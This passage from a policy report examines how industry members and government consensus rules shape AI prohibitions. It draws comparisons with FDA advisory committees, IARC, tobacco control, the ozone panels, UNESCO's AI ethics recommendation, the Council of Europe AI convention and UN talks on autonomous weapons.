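In their statement on the final chapter, the chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, and called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They did not say who had asked for which concession, although their notes on earlier drafts sometimes had.

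### Who signed

The companies' remaining leverage was that they could refuse to sign. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. These public exit threats concerned signing a document rather than staying on a committee. An unnamed civil society representative told the investigators that a code without the companies would be "a joke", so the drafters would concede "enough to get them to sign".

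Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing by 30 July 2025, and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta's refusal did not remove any text from the code or release Meta from the AI Act. The HLEG had no such law behind it. Google's doubts may still have led to concessions before publication. We cannot tell from the drafts, because they do not show what the chairs would have written if every company had been certain to sign.

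Some critics of the industry also considered leaving, and Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them, even though their presence helped legitimise it. The privacy advocates who left the American talks on facial recognition had faced the same choice.

### The Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum

The AI Act's two standing advisory bodies treat industry in opposite ways: the Advisory Forum admits its representatives and the Scientific Panel excludes them.

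The European Commission gives the forum's 174 members two-year terms, renewable once, and expects them to work in plenary meetings and in smaller groups on particular subjects. Five organisations have permanent seats: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and three European standards bodies. The members elect co-chairs, and write opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the AI Board, a committee of national representatives, asks.

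The panel has greater powers, though it cannot ban a model. If it issues a formal alert about a model, the Commission may subject that model to the rules on systemic risk, even if it was trained with less computing power than the Act's threshold. Companies that signed the code must also consider information from the panel when they list possible risks, so a warning about discrimination, for example, could restore some of what the third draft removed.

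The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) thought the rules on the panel's independence might be too weak in practice, and wrote to the Commission in September 2024, before the panel existed. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) objected to the Act's instruction to "actively manage" conflicts of interest. It argued that AI companies had funded so many academics and think tanks that the Commission could only eliminate conflicts by excluding everyone who had them. It also warned that companies could go to court to overturn decisions based on the advice of a panel that was not impartial, as had happened in a pharmaceuticals case that March. It suggested that experts with conflicts could sit on the forum instead of the panel if too few independent experts were available.

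ICCL's argument has a weak point. ICCL told the Commission that impartial experts would not be hard to find, but it also quoted an American official who said that truly neutral academics were becoming rare. If the official was right, a complete exclusion could leave the panel short of people who understand the most advanced models.

The panel's declarations of interest are public, unlike the HLEG's. But its ban on members with jobs or contracts at AI providers may not cover the indirect funding that worried ICCL, such as a company's grant to a professor's university.

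Both bodies have had little time to show whether these differences matter. Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and the companies that signed the code now meet in a taskforce to discuss how to apply it. The panel's special meeting in October 2026 dealt with loss of control, one of the code's four compulsory risks. The forum started with its rules of procedure, which the Commission says members will vote on. Those rules could determine whether one company can delay an opinion and whether a minority can publish its objections.

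## Does industry participation change what expert committees conclude in other fields?

The EU's Advisory Forum and Scientific Panel are too new to show whether industry members change a committee's advice. Drug regulation has a longer record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve particular drugs. Members declare their financial ties to drug companies and often vote in public, so researchers can check whether those with ties vote differently. On balance, members with ties seem to favour drug companies slightly, but the effect depends heavily on the kind of tie, and some researchers find no effect.

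### Votes on new drugs

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 FDA drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At the start of each meeting, an official read out the members' declared ties, such as shares, consulting fees and research grants. The researchers noted whether each tie was to the maker of the drug under review or to a competitor. The person who recorded the votes could not see the members' ties.

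At least one voter declared an industry tie at 73 percent of the meetings, and the FDA almost never excluded anyone for having one. But only 76 meetings included a usable yes-or-no vote on a specific drug. Of these, 34 were unanimous, so they could not show whether members with ties voted differently from their colleagues. The researchers also dropped the meetings where no voter had a tie, which left 23. A voter had a tie to the drug's own maker in only 11 of those.

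Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analyzed a much larger dataset of 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members whose only tie was to the company seeking approval (the sponsor) from members who also had ties to its competitors.

In the table, a figure above 1 means that members with the tie were more likely to favour the drug.

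| Member's tie | Lurie and colleagues (ratio of probabilities) | Pham-Kanter (ratio of odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Any company | 1.10 | Not reported as one group |
| The drug's maker | 0.74, not significant | 1.49, if the member had no other ties |
| A competitor | 1.20 | No detectable difference |
| Both | Not separated | 1.16, not significant |
| Advisory board of the maker alone | Not separated | 4.97 |

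Odds ratios look larger than the differences in behaviour they describe. If members without ties vote for a drug 60 percent of the time, an odds ratio of 1.49 means that members tied only to the sponsor would vote for it 69 percent of the time. On the same assumption, members who sit on the sponsor's advisory board but not on a competitor's would vote for it 88 percent of the time.

The two studies reached different results on ties to competitors. Lurie and colleagues were puzzled to find that members with ties to a rival company were more likely to support the drug. They suggested that a tie to any company might reflect a generally friendly attitude to industry, or that the FDA had already screened out the members closest to the drug's maker. Pham-Kanter's result deserves more weight because her sample was much larger and Lurie's estimate for ties to the maker rested on 11 meetings.

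Members tied to one sponsor may vote differently from members tied to several for a few reasons. A consultant who works for rival companies does not depend on any one of them, and one client's gain may be another's loss. Companies may also hire such people for their expertise rather than their loyalty. Someone on a single company's advisory board may have helped to plan the drug's trials, and would then be judging their own work. The company may also have invited them because they already believed in the drug, in which case the tie did not cause the vote. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), a press release about the study, reports that members who took speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

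Even if industry ties bias some members' votes, they may rarely change a committee's decision. A typical meeting in the 2006 study had about 13 voters. If two of them had ties only to the sponsor, and each became nine percentage points more likely to vote yes, the expected number of yes votes would rise by about a fifth of a vote.

When Lurie and colleagues removed every voter with an industry tie, the margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but no decision was reversed. Part of that shift is arithmetic, since removing two people from a 10–0 vote reduces the margin whatever their motives. The researchers also overstated their main result when they wrote that each member with a tie made the meeting 10 percent more likely to favour the drug. Their figure compares individuals' votes, so it cannot be applied to a whole committee's decision.

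Industry ties can, however, change the outcome when a vote is close. In 2005 an FDA committee reviewed three painkillers suspected of causing heart attacks. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 percent for members without ties. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. This meeting is not in Lurie and colleagues' figures because it took place after the period they studied and the FDA did not class it as a meeting about a specific product.

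### Later studies of the same committees

Researchers have since confirmed the direction of the effect more often than its size. *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (2020), a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, pooled four studies of drug committees. Favourable recommendations were 1.20 times as likely where there were financial ties, with a margin of error from 0.99 to 1.45, which just includes no effect. The reviewers warned that most of the studies they examined compared documents that might differ in other ways, such as the drugs they covered.

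Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between industry ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with ties were more likely to vote against approval. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than financial ties did. Congress later passed a law to make committees more independent, which in effect excluded members with conflicts. Average expertise then fell sharply and votes for approval rose, so the law may have made committees more lenient.

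An earlier paper by Golec and Cooper compared whole committees. Gaffney (2015) reports in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* that committees with conflicts recommended approval 70.0 percent of the time, compared with 69.1 percent for committees without them. The figure was 80 percent when the conflict favoured the drug. Golec and Cooper argued that the committees were probably not being misled, because the FDA's own approval rates were similar. But the FDA reads the committees' advice before it decides, so its decisions are a poor independent check on that advice.

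Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand's *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether members' financial ties affected their votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of praising the drug compared with speakers without them. Some were patients whose travel the drug company had paid for. A company that loses its influence over committee members' votes can therefore still influence the testimony they hear.

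Committee members who represent the public can have industry ties too. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11 percent, the money came from the company whose drug was under review. The study did not test whether these representatives voted differently, but its findings are a reason not to assume that every civil society seat on a committee is a counterweight to industry.

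Regulators can find experts with few ties if they try. Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, found that the share of members reporting a conflict on the main US vaccine committee fell from 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. Most of the remaining ties were research grants. These figures don't show whether the committee lost expertise in the process, as Cooper and Golec's result would suggest.

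The FDA already keeps company employees out of most votes. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, explains that the committees reviewing opioids may include one industry representative, who cannot vote and is exempt from the conflict rules. In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would stop appointing company employees as members where the law allowed, except in rare cases where nobody else had the necessary expertise. BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’* reports that Kanter doubted this would "move the needle much" and notes that a 1997 law requires industry involvement.

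### Specialists who may speak but not draft

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), can use experts with conflicts of interest without letting them decide its conclusions. Its working groups judge how strong the evidence is that a substance or activity causes cancer. The agency does not recommend bans, but regulators and courts rely on its classifications.

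Under IARC's rules, last amended in January 2019 (IARC, 2019), the members of a working group write the review and choose the classification. An "invited specialist" is someone whose knowledge the group needs but whose conflict of interest rules out membership. Specialists can join the discussion and answer questions, but they cannot chair a meeting, draft text about the cancer data or take part in the classification. Observers, including people sent by companies, have an even smaller role.

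The agency used the same categories when it revised the rules themselves. IARC's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018) lists the attendees of a November meeting in Lyon and their interests. The list shows that one observer worked for a consulting firm that the American Beverage Association had paid to prepare comments and to send her there. Readers can also tell from her listing as an observer what she was not allowed to do.

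The rule also covers non-commercial interests. In 2015 a working group classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. One invited specialist, Christopher Portier, worked part-time for an environmental advocacy group. Critics complained that he had influenced the decision despite the rule, which is hard to disprove when a specialist can speak throughout the discussion. A company scientist in the same position could mislead a group without drafting any text, by leaving something out.

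IARC's method would have considerably changed the procedure in the European Commission's HLEG. Bergmann of Zalando could have explained how companies use scoring and identification systems, but neither he nor the other industry members could have helped write the list of red lines or negotiate its wording. The rule would have excluded company employees whether they supported or opposed prohibitions.

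### Keeping the tobacco industry out

Tobacco control goes further than IARC. According to the WHO guidelines, Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty adopted in 2003, obliges governments setting or carrying out health policies on tobacco to protect those policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests", as far as national law allows.

Members of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control adopted the *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* in November 2008. The guidelines advise governments to meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, and to keep anyone employed by the industry off committees that make tobacco or public health policy. According to a summary by the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026), the guidelines carry some legal weight because governments must take them into account when interpreting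 their duties under the treaty.

The rule rests on the industry's history. Internal documents released through American lawsuits in the 1990s showed that tobacco companies had known about the dangers of smoking while they paid for research intended to keep the question open. Health officials also want people to stop using the product altogether, so they have little to negotiate with the industry, and they do not need its help to establish that smoking causes cancer.

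The effect of Article 5.3 is difficult to measure. Governments have applied it unevenly, and those that apply it strictly may be the ones that already wanted strong tobacco laws. If so, anyone comparing strict and lax countries would mistake the effects of political will for the effects of the rule.

### Company engineers on the ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that industry members do not always weaken a limit. In this 1987 treaty, governments agreed to cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans and to clean electronic circuits. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and its committees advise on how to replace such chemicals. Engineers from companies that made or used these chemicals sat on the committees and helped write the reports. Developed countries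 nevertheless ended nearly all production of CFCs by 1996, and developing countries followed by 2010.

One explanation is that governments had legally committed to halving the use of the main CFCs before the panels existed, so the engineers could advise on how quickly each use could end but could not block the cuts. A company that exaggerated the difficulties risked being unprepared when the cuts came. Before the treaty, CFC producers had spent years disputing the science and opposing regulation. DuPont, the largest producer, did not promise to stop making the chemicals until March 1988, six months after governments signed.

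Substitutes also made agreement easier. Chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, and electronics companies found that they could clean many circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. But this explanation is hard to separate from the first, because the commitment helped to create the substitutes that later made it easy to keep. DuPont had largely shelved its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it as a treaty came closer.

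The design of the panels probably also helped. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the panels offer technical options while governments decide policy. The committees brought together producers, users, officials and academics, whose interests differed. An engineer who said a replacement was impossible might be sitting beside someone from another company who was already using it. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, gives the panels much of the credit for the speed of the phase-out. He argues that companies sent good engineers because the meetings helped the companies solve their own technical problems.

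The pesticide methyl bromide allows a rough test of these explanations. It also damages the ozone layer, and the same system of panels advised on replacing it. Developed countries had to stop most uses by 2005, but the treaty allowed "critical-use" exemptions for farmers who had no workable alternative. American growers of strawberries and other crops argued that they had none, and for 2005 the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. Ending most of these exemptions took more than another decade.

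A legal deadline and a technical panel were therefore not enough for a quick phase-out where substitutes were poor. They still mattered, because governments had to justify and renew the exemptions, and the exempted amounts shrank over time. On the five-step scale, the limit stayed at prohibition with exceptions, and growers never got it reduced to a condition or a concern.

### Who becomes an expert?

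Studies of votes compare people who are already on a committee, so they miss any influence that companies have over who becomes an expert. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare how large technology companies fund universities with the methods of the tobacco industry. They argue that funding helps a company look responsible, influence which questions researchers ask, and find academics whose views it likes. At four leading North American universities, they found that technology companies had funded more than half of the computer science professors whose funding sources they could trace.

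Mohamed Abdalla described a selection effect in the HLEG's case, and a hypothetical example shows how large it could be. In a field of 100 academics, half oppose a proposed ban. Companies then pay for 50 new posts, and 40 go to opponents of the ban. Opponents now make up 60 percent of the field, so a committee of 20 chosen at random would include 12 of them on average instead of ten. This shift could happen without any company influencing a committee member's opinion.

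This kind of selection makes the drug studies harder to interpret in two ways. If researchers compared votes in the imaginary field, they would find that funded academics opposed the ban 80 percent of the time and unfunded academics 50 percent, although nobody had changed their mind because of the money. If companies funded almost everyone, there would be too few unfunded members for a comparison, and a study might find no effect even though industry had shaped the whole field.

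The counterargument is that industry funding does not determine what experts conclude. Pham-Kanter found no detectable bias among members with ties to several companies, and on Cooper and Golec's broader measure, members with ties judged drugs more harshly. HLEG academics with funding ties denied that the money had affected their work. Professors may also seek company money simply because AI research needs expensive computing power. The comparison with tobacco is weakest here because cigarette companies funded research to obscure a danger they already understood, while some AI companies publish evidence of their own systems' failures.

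These replies are stronger against the charge that money buys individual opinions than against the charge of selection. The Abdallas' figures show that ties are common, but not how funded professors would vote on a red line. To find out, researchers would need to compare applicants who won company funding with similar applicants who narrowly missed it. They would also need to study influences other than money. In the Cochrane review, guidelines with a radiologist among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening, although with only 12 guidelines the result is uncertain. A university scientist who has spent a career building AI systems may feel a similar loyalty to the technology without taking anything from a company.

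### Committees on AI

An AI committee that excluded company employees could lose more knowledge than a drug committee does. A company that wants a drug approved must give the FDA its trial results, so outside experts can judge the drug without having worked for its maker. Outside experts on AI often depend on what developers choose to publish, especially about unreleased models. The FDA's exception for expertise found only inside a company is supposed to be rare, but an AI committee could need a similar exception routinely for some questions about the most advanced models.

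IARC's arrangement fits this problem fairly well. Company staff could attend as invited specialists, explain how a model works and what their tests found, and leave the drafting to others. The committee would still need a way to check what they said. The AI Act's Scientific Panel, which excludes developers' employees, can ask the European Commission to demand information from a company. A committee without that power would have to trust its invited specialists.

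Excluding industry entirely, as in tobacco control, makes most sense where a government wants to eliminate a whole product, such as apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Lawmakers do not need the sellers' advice to know what those apps do. Exclusion makes less sense for general-purpose models, which governments want companies to keep developing under limits.

Company engineers helped most on the ozone panels, where the law had already settled the goal. An AI committee could likewise ask them how to detect a forbidden use or test for a forbidden capability. Asking them whether to forbid it at all would put them in the position of CFC producers before the 1987 Montreal Protocol. As with CFCs, it also matters whether companies have a substitute. A company can check customers' identities without scoring their character, but a developer asked not to build a certain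 capability may have nothing to sell instead.

Inviting several AI companies might not balance their interests either. Ties to rival drug companies may cancel out because the companies want different results, but leading AI developers would all have the same reason to object to a red line on a capability they all hope to sell. The ozone committees had members from companies that bought the chemicals as well as companies that made them. An AI committee could likewise include members from hospitals, banks or insurers that would be harmed by a failure.

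The drug studies may also understate how much company members influence AI committees. They mostly cover consultants and shareholders, who have weaker reasons to defend a company than its employees do. They also measure effects on votes, and a slightly biased member shifts the expected tally on an FDA committee by a fraction of a vote. Under a consensus rule, the same member can block the text.

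## What happens to AI prohibitions when governments must agree?

A government can block a prohibition under a consensus rule just as a company can, and it has its own interests to protect, such as those of its army and police. In three recent processes, only governments decided the final text. The members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, added a prohibition to a voluntary document in 2021. Negotiators at the Council of Europe reduced proposed bans to a duty to consider them. In November 2026, the parties to a UN weapons convention dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" from their plan for talks on autonomous weapons. Governments can therefore weaken red lines even when no companies are members, but they sometimes strengthen them too.

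### A prohibition that governments added

In March 2020, UNESCO's director-general appointed 24 independent experts to draft a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Their first text, the *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), came out in May. They then held a public consultation, which drew more than 50,000 comments, and revised the text as the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Neither draft mentions social scoring or mass surveillance.

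Government delegates approved UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) on 25 June 2021. Paragraph 26 had a new final sentence: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". It is unclear who proposed it. UNESCO staff had revised the text in January and February 2021 in response to comments from 48 member states. Delegates then met online in April and June, with three weeks of consultations in between.

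The sentence probably dates from the governments' talks rather than the staff's revision. In April the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital (GPD) reviewed the draft that went to the delegates. In *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), GPD quoted another sentence from the same paragraph and called it too narrow, but did not mention scoring. In August GPD welcomed the fact that the text "now" named social scoring and mass surveillance. The European Commission had proposed a ban on social scoring on 21 April, five days before the delegates first met, so some delegates may have borrowed the idea.

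The rest of the paragraph became stricter as well, while the general duty to avoid bias became slightly weaker.

| Subject | Experts, May 2020 | Experts, September 2020 | Governments, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the text's basic values | No "excessive negative infringement" | No "negative infringement" | No infringement, and no violation or abuse of human rights |
| Life and death decisions | Humans keep ultimate responsibility for all decisions | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision, also where the effects are hard to reverse |
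| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Silence | Silence | Prohibition, in a non-binding text |
| Bias | "All efforts" to avoid it | "All efforts" to avoid it | "All reasonable efforts" to avoid it |

Governments weakened some other passages. In September 2020 the experts had written that people have a right to be aware when an algorithm is making a decision. In the June text, people "should be fully informed", which is a broader duty but no longer a right. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) explains that some states did not want to go beyond the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

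The chair's procedure made the text harder to weaken. Delegates agreed to discuss only amendments that were important to a country, concerned substance and kept the text effective. The chair turned away late amendments, and many delegates withdrew proposals that nobody else supported. Delegates still had to work through more than 300 amendments in a little over 40 hours, or about eight minutes each.

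Russia and Iran tried to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights, but the original wording stayed. They also asked for a reference to domestic legislation in a paragraph on open data. A large majority refused, partly because delegates had already reached an understanding not to weaken the text. Russia had its concern noted in the rapporteur's report rather than block the paragraph. In practice, the draft stood unless an objector persuaded the others to change it. UNESCO can also adopt a recommendation by simple majority, so a state that held out might have lost a vote.

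### Why did UNESCO's members accept it?

All 193 member states adopted the recommendation by acclamation in November 2021. Global Issues' *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that they included countries known to use AI for the kind of surveillance the recommendation opposes. These governments risked little by agreeing, because the text is voluntary and does not define mass surveillance, so a government can describe its own system as targeted. According to South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*, UNESCO's lead spokeswoman on the guidelines, Gabriela Ramos, called these surveillance technologies invasive but did not name a country or company that used them.

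There is direct evidence that the recommendation's voluntary status helped. When Russia and Iran wanted to mention domestic legislation, other delegates replied that this was unnecessary because the recommendation was not binding. GPD also noted that many states stressed during the negotiations that the text was entirely voluntary.

But voluntary status cannot be the whole explanation, because the HLEG dropped the prohibitions from its ethics guidelines, which were also voluntary. One difference is that UNESCO addressed governments, as the HLEG did when it later recommended a ban on mass scoring. Few companies outside the surveillance business stood to lose a product if states stopped scoring their citizens.

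The absence of the United States probably mattered less. The country had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and attended the 2021 talks only as an observer. As a member, it might have objected to the words "mass surveillance", since its intelligence agencies collect data on a large scale. It had less reason to defend social scoring, which American officials criticised China for using. China and Russia, two of the governments most likely to feel accused, were members and joined the acclamation. Other members could also have outvoted the United States, although UNESCO would probably have tried to avoid a vote against one of its largest potential funders.

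### From bans to a duty to consider them

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty, so governments that ratify it must follow it. An advisory committee of government representatives did the preparatory work between 2019 and 2021. Companies and civil society groups took part but had no vote.

In December 2021 the committee recommended that a future treaty allow for full or partial moratoriums or bans on AI applications that pose an unacceptable risk. It drew attention to biometric systems that identify people or infer their characteristics or emotions, particularly if they lead to mass surveillance, and to social scoring that determines access to essential services.

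A new committee then negotiated the treaty. Its July 2023 working draft no longer named either kind of system, but still required each government to set up a mechanism for a moratorium or ban on uses that the government considered incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 16 of the final treaty requires each government only to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for such uses.

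A government can meet that duty by studying a use and deciding to allow it, so the final text is closer to a concern than to a condition on the five-step scale, though it does oblige governments to consider the matter. The advisory committee's proposal is harder to place because it left open which uses the treaty would ban. It still came closer to a prohibition than either of the two later texts, since it gave examples and treated bans as a normal response to unacceptable risk.

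Article 3 narrows the duty further. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each government chooses between applying the convention's rules and taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice. Governments also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention doesn't cover national defence. A government might therefore not have to assess an intelligence agency's surveillance program, even though such a program is an obvious candidate for a ban.

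No company took part in drafting these clauses. In January 2023 the committee moved the drafting to a group open only to governments and others that could become parties, such as the EU. Observers from companies and civil society could still comment at full meetings but could not follow the bargaining over each sentence. Euractiv, a news site on EU policy, reported at the time that the United States had asked for the closed group because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to outsiders.

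Excluding companies neither protected the bans nor removed industry's influence. The United States, home to most of the largest AI developers, pressed for a treaty that would bind only the public sector by default. It may have been defending its companies, avoiding a treaty that would need new laws from Congress, or both. European governments had a reason to compromise, because a treaty without the United States would have covered few of the leading developers. Because the drafting was closed, outsiders cannot tell which delegation weakened the clause on bans or what it received in return.

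Regional representation in the talks was also uneven. Schwab and colleagues note that none of the non-European participants came from South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana did not join the committee as observers until 2025, after governments had finished the text.

The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Ten parties signed that day, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU. By the spring of 2025, Canada, Japan and Switzerland had also signed, but no party had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

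### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, and a group of government experts has met since 2017 to discuss whether autonomous weapons need their own. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol or even an agenda.

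The rule has not always prevented a ban. In 1995 the parties agreed by consensus to prohibit laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined that protocol. The ban was narrow, so armies could still use lasers for purposes such as measuring distance, and hardly any army relied on the prohibited weapon. Autonomous weapons are a harder case. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that armies are increasingly deploying them, particularly drones, in conflicts including those in Ukraine, Lebanon and Iran.

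The draft rules that the expert group discussed in 2025 would have prohibited autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, for example because they are inherently indiscriminate, and placed conditions on the rest, such as appropriate human judgement and control. The prohibition would add little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross has asked for more since 2021, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated the call for a binding instrument in August 2026. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

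On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) called the expert group's report heavily watered down and blamed both governments.

### How the Review Conference lost the word "prohibitions"

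The parties met again in Geneva from 16 November for a Review Conference, which takes place about every five years and can order negotiations on a new protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates by video to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to a count by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

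Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold followed the changes to the proposed mandate. Delegates negotiated much of the mandate in closed meetings.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
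| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus |

The final wording commits governments to more talks but leaves open whether the result will be binding or forbid anything. On the five-step scale, the mandate fell from a commitment to negotiate prohibitions to no mention of them. The mandate was never a red line itself, and governments could still write one into the instrument, but the consensus requirement lets Russia, the United States or any other party block that too.

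Løvold reports that Russia objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorised him to agree to any negotiations. Løvold openly criticises the outcome and relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors, so the details of the last night are less certain than the final text. News coverage supports his general account. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker agreement to Russia's opposition, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blamed both Russia and the United States. Løvold says both governments gradually weakened the text during the week, but the objections he reports from early Saturday are Russia's.

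Russia and the United States have both argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. They also have large arms industries, and a binding rule could stop them from using weapons that an opponent might keep. Neither government needed a company in the negotiations to have these reasons for resisting a ban. Arms makers may well have lobbied them beforehand, but both governments would have military reasons to resist even without that lobbying.

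The result looks like a clear example of Underdal's least ambitious programme, but the majority also had a choice. It could have refused the empty mandate and let the conference fail, which would have strengthened the case for taking the issue elsewhere. Accepting the mandate kept the talks alive but also let opponents argue that the proper forum was already dealing with the matter.

In 2021, Russia joined the consensus at UNESCO on a text advising that life-and-death decisions should not normally be left to AI. Five years later, it refused even to negotiate prohibitions on weapons that make such decisions. The comparison is imperfect because different officials handled the two texts and Russia had gone to war in between. Still, it suggests that a government will accept a broad principle in a voluntary document but resist the same idea when it might become law.

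### Votes in the General Assembly

In the UN General Assembly, each country has one vote and none has a veto. The Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

A UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons had the support of 163 states in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Russia voted against the 2023, 2024 and 2025 resolutions. The United States supported the 2023 resolution but opposed the 2025 one.

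These majorities do not show that 160 governments want a ban, because none of the resolutions forbids a weapon, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. In 2023 the Assembly expressed concern and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2024 it set up consultations in New York, and in 2025 it urged the parties to the weapons convention to finish their work with a view to future negotiations. The 98 states that backed a binding instrument in Geneva are a better measure of support for new law, though they did not all want the same prohibitions. The two counts also cover different groups, since not every UN member belongs to the weapons convention.

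Some governments oppose the General Assembly route. India voted against the 2023 resolution, arguing that a parallel process would undermine the convention, where the major military powers take part. That argument would be stronger if the convention were producing rules those powers accepted.

### The price of leaving consensus behind

Supporters of a ban could ask the General Assembly to launch treaty negotiations or start negotiations themselves, as supporters of other weapons treaties have done. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus. Within days, its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty forbids governments to export weapons they know would be used for genocide or crimes against humanity.

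The vote preserved that prohibition, but negotiators had already written the text to suit the large exporters. Russia and China abstained from the vote. China joined the treaty in 2020, but Russia has not joined and the United States has never ratified it.

Campaigners pursued a ban on anti-personnel landmines without first seeking a text that every power could accept. After parties to the weapons convention agreed only on restrictions in 1996, a group of governments negotiated a complete ban outside the UN and signed it in 1997. More than 160 states joined and destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia and China did not join, but the ban made landmines disreputable enough that the United States restricted its own use of them for many years.

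Russia's absence from the treaty eventually weakened the ban among its neighbours. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the military threat from Russia. The treaty is still a ban, with no exceptions for countries that feel threatened, but it now binds fewer governments. A weaker treaty that Russia had signed might have kept those five countries in, or Russia might have ignored it.

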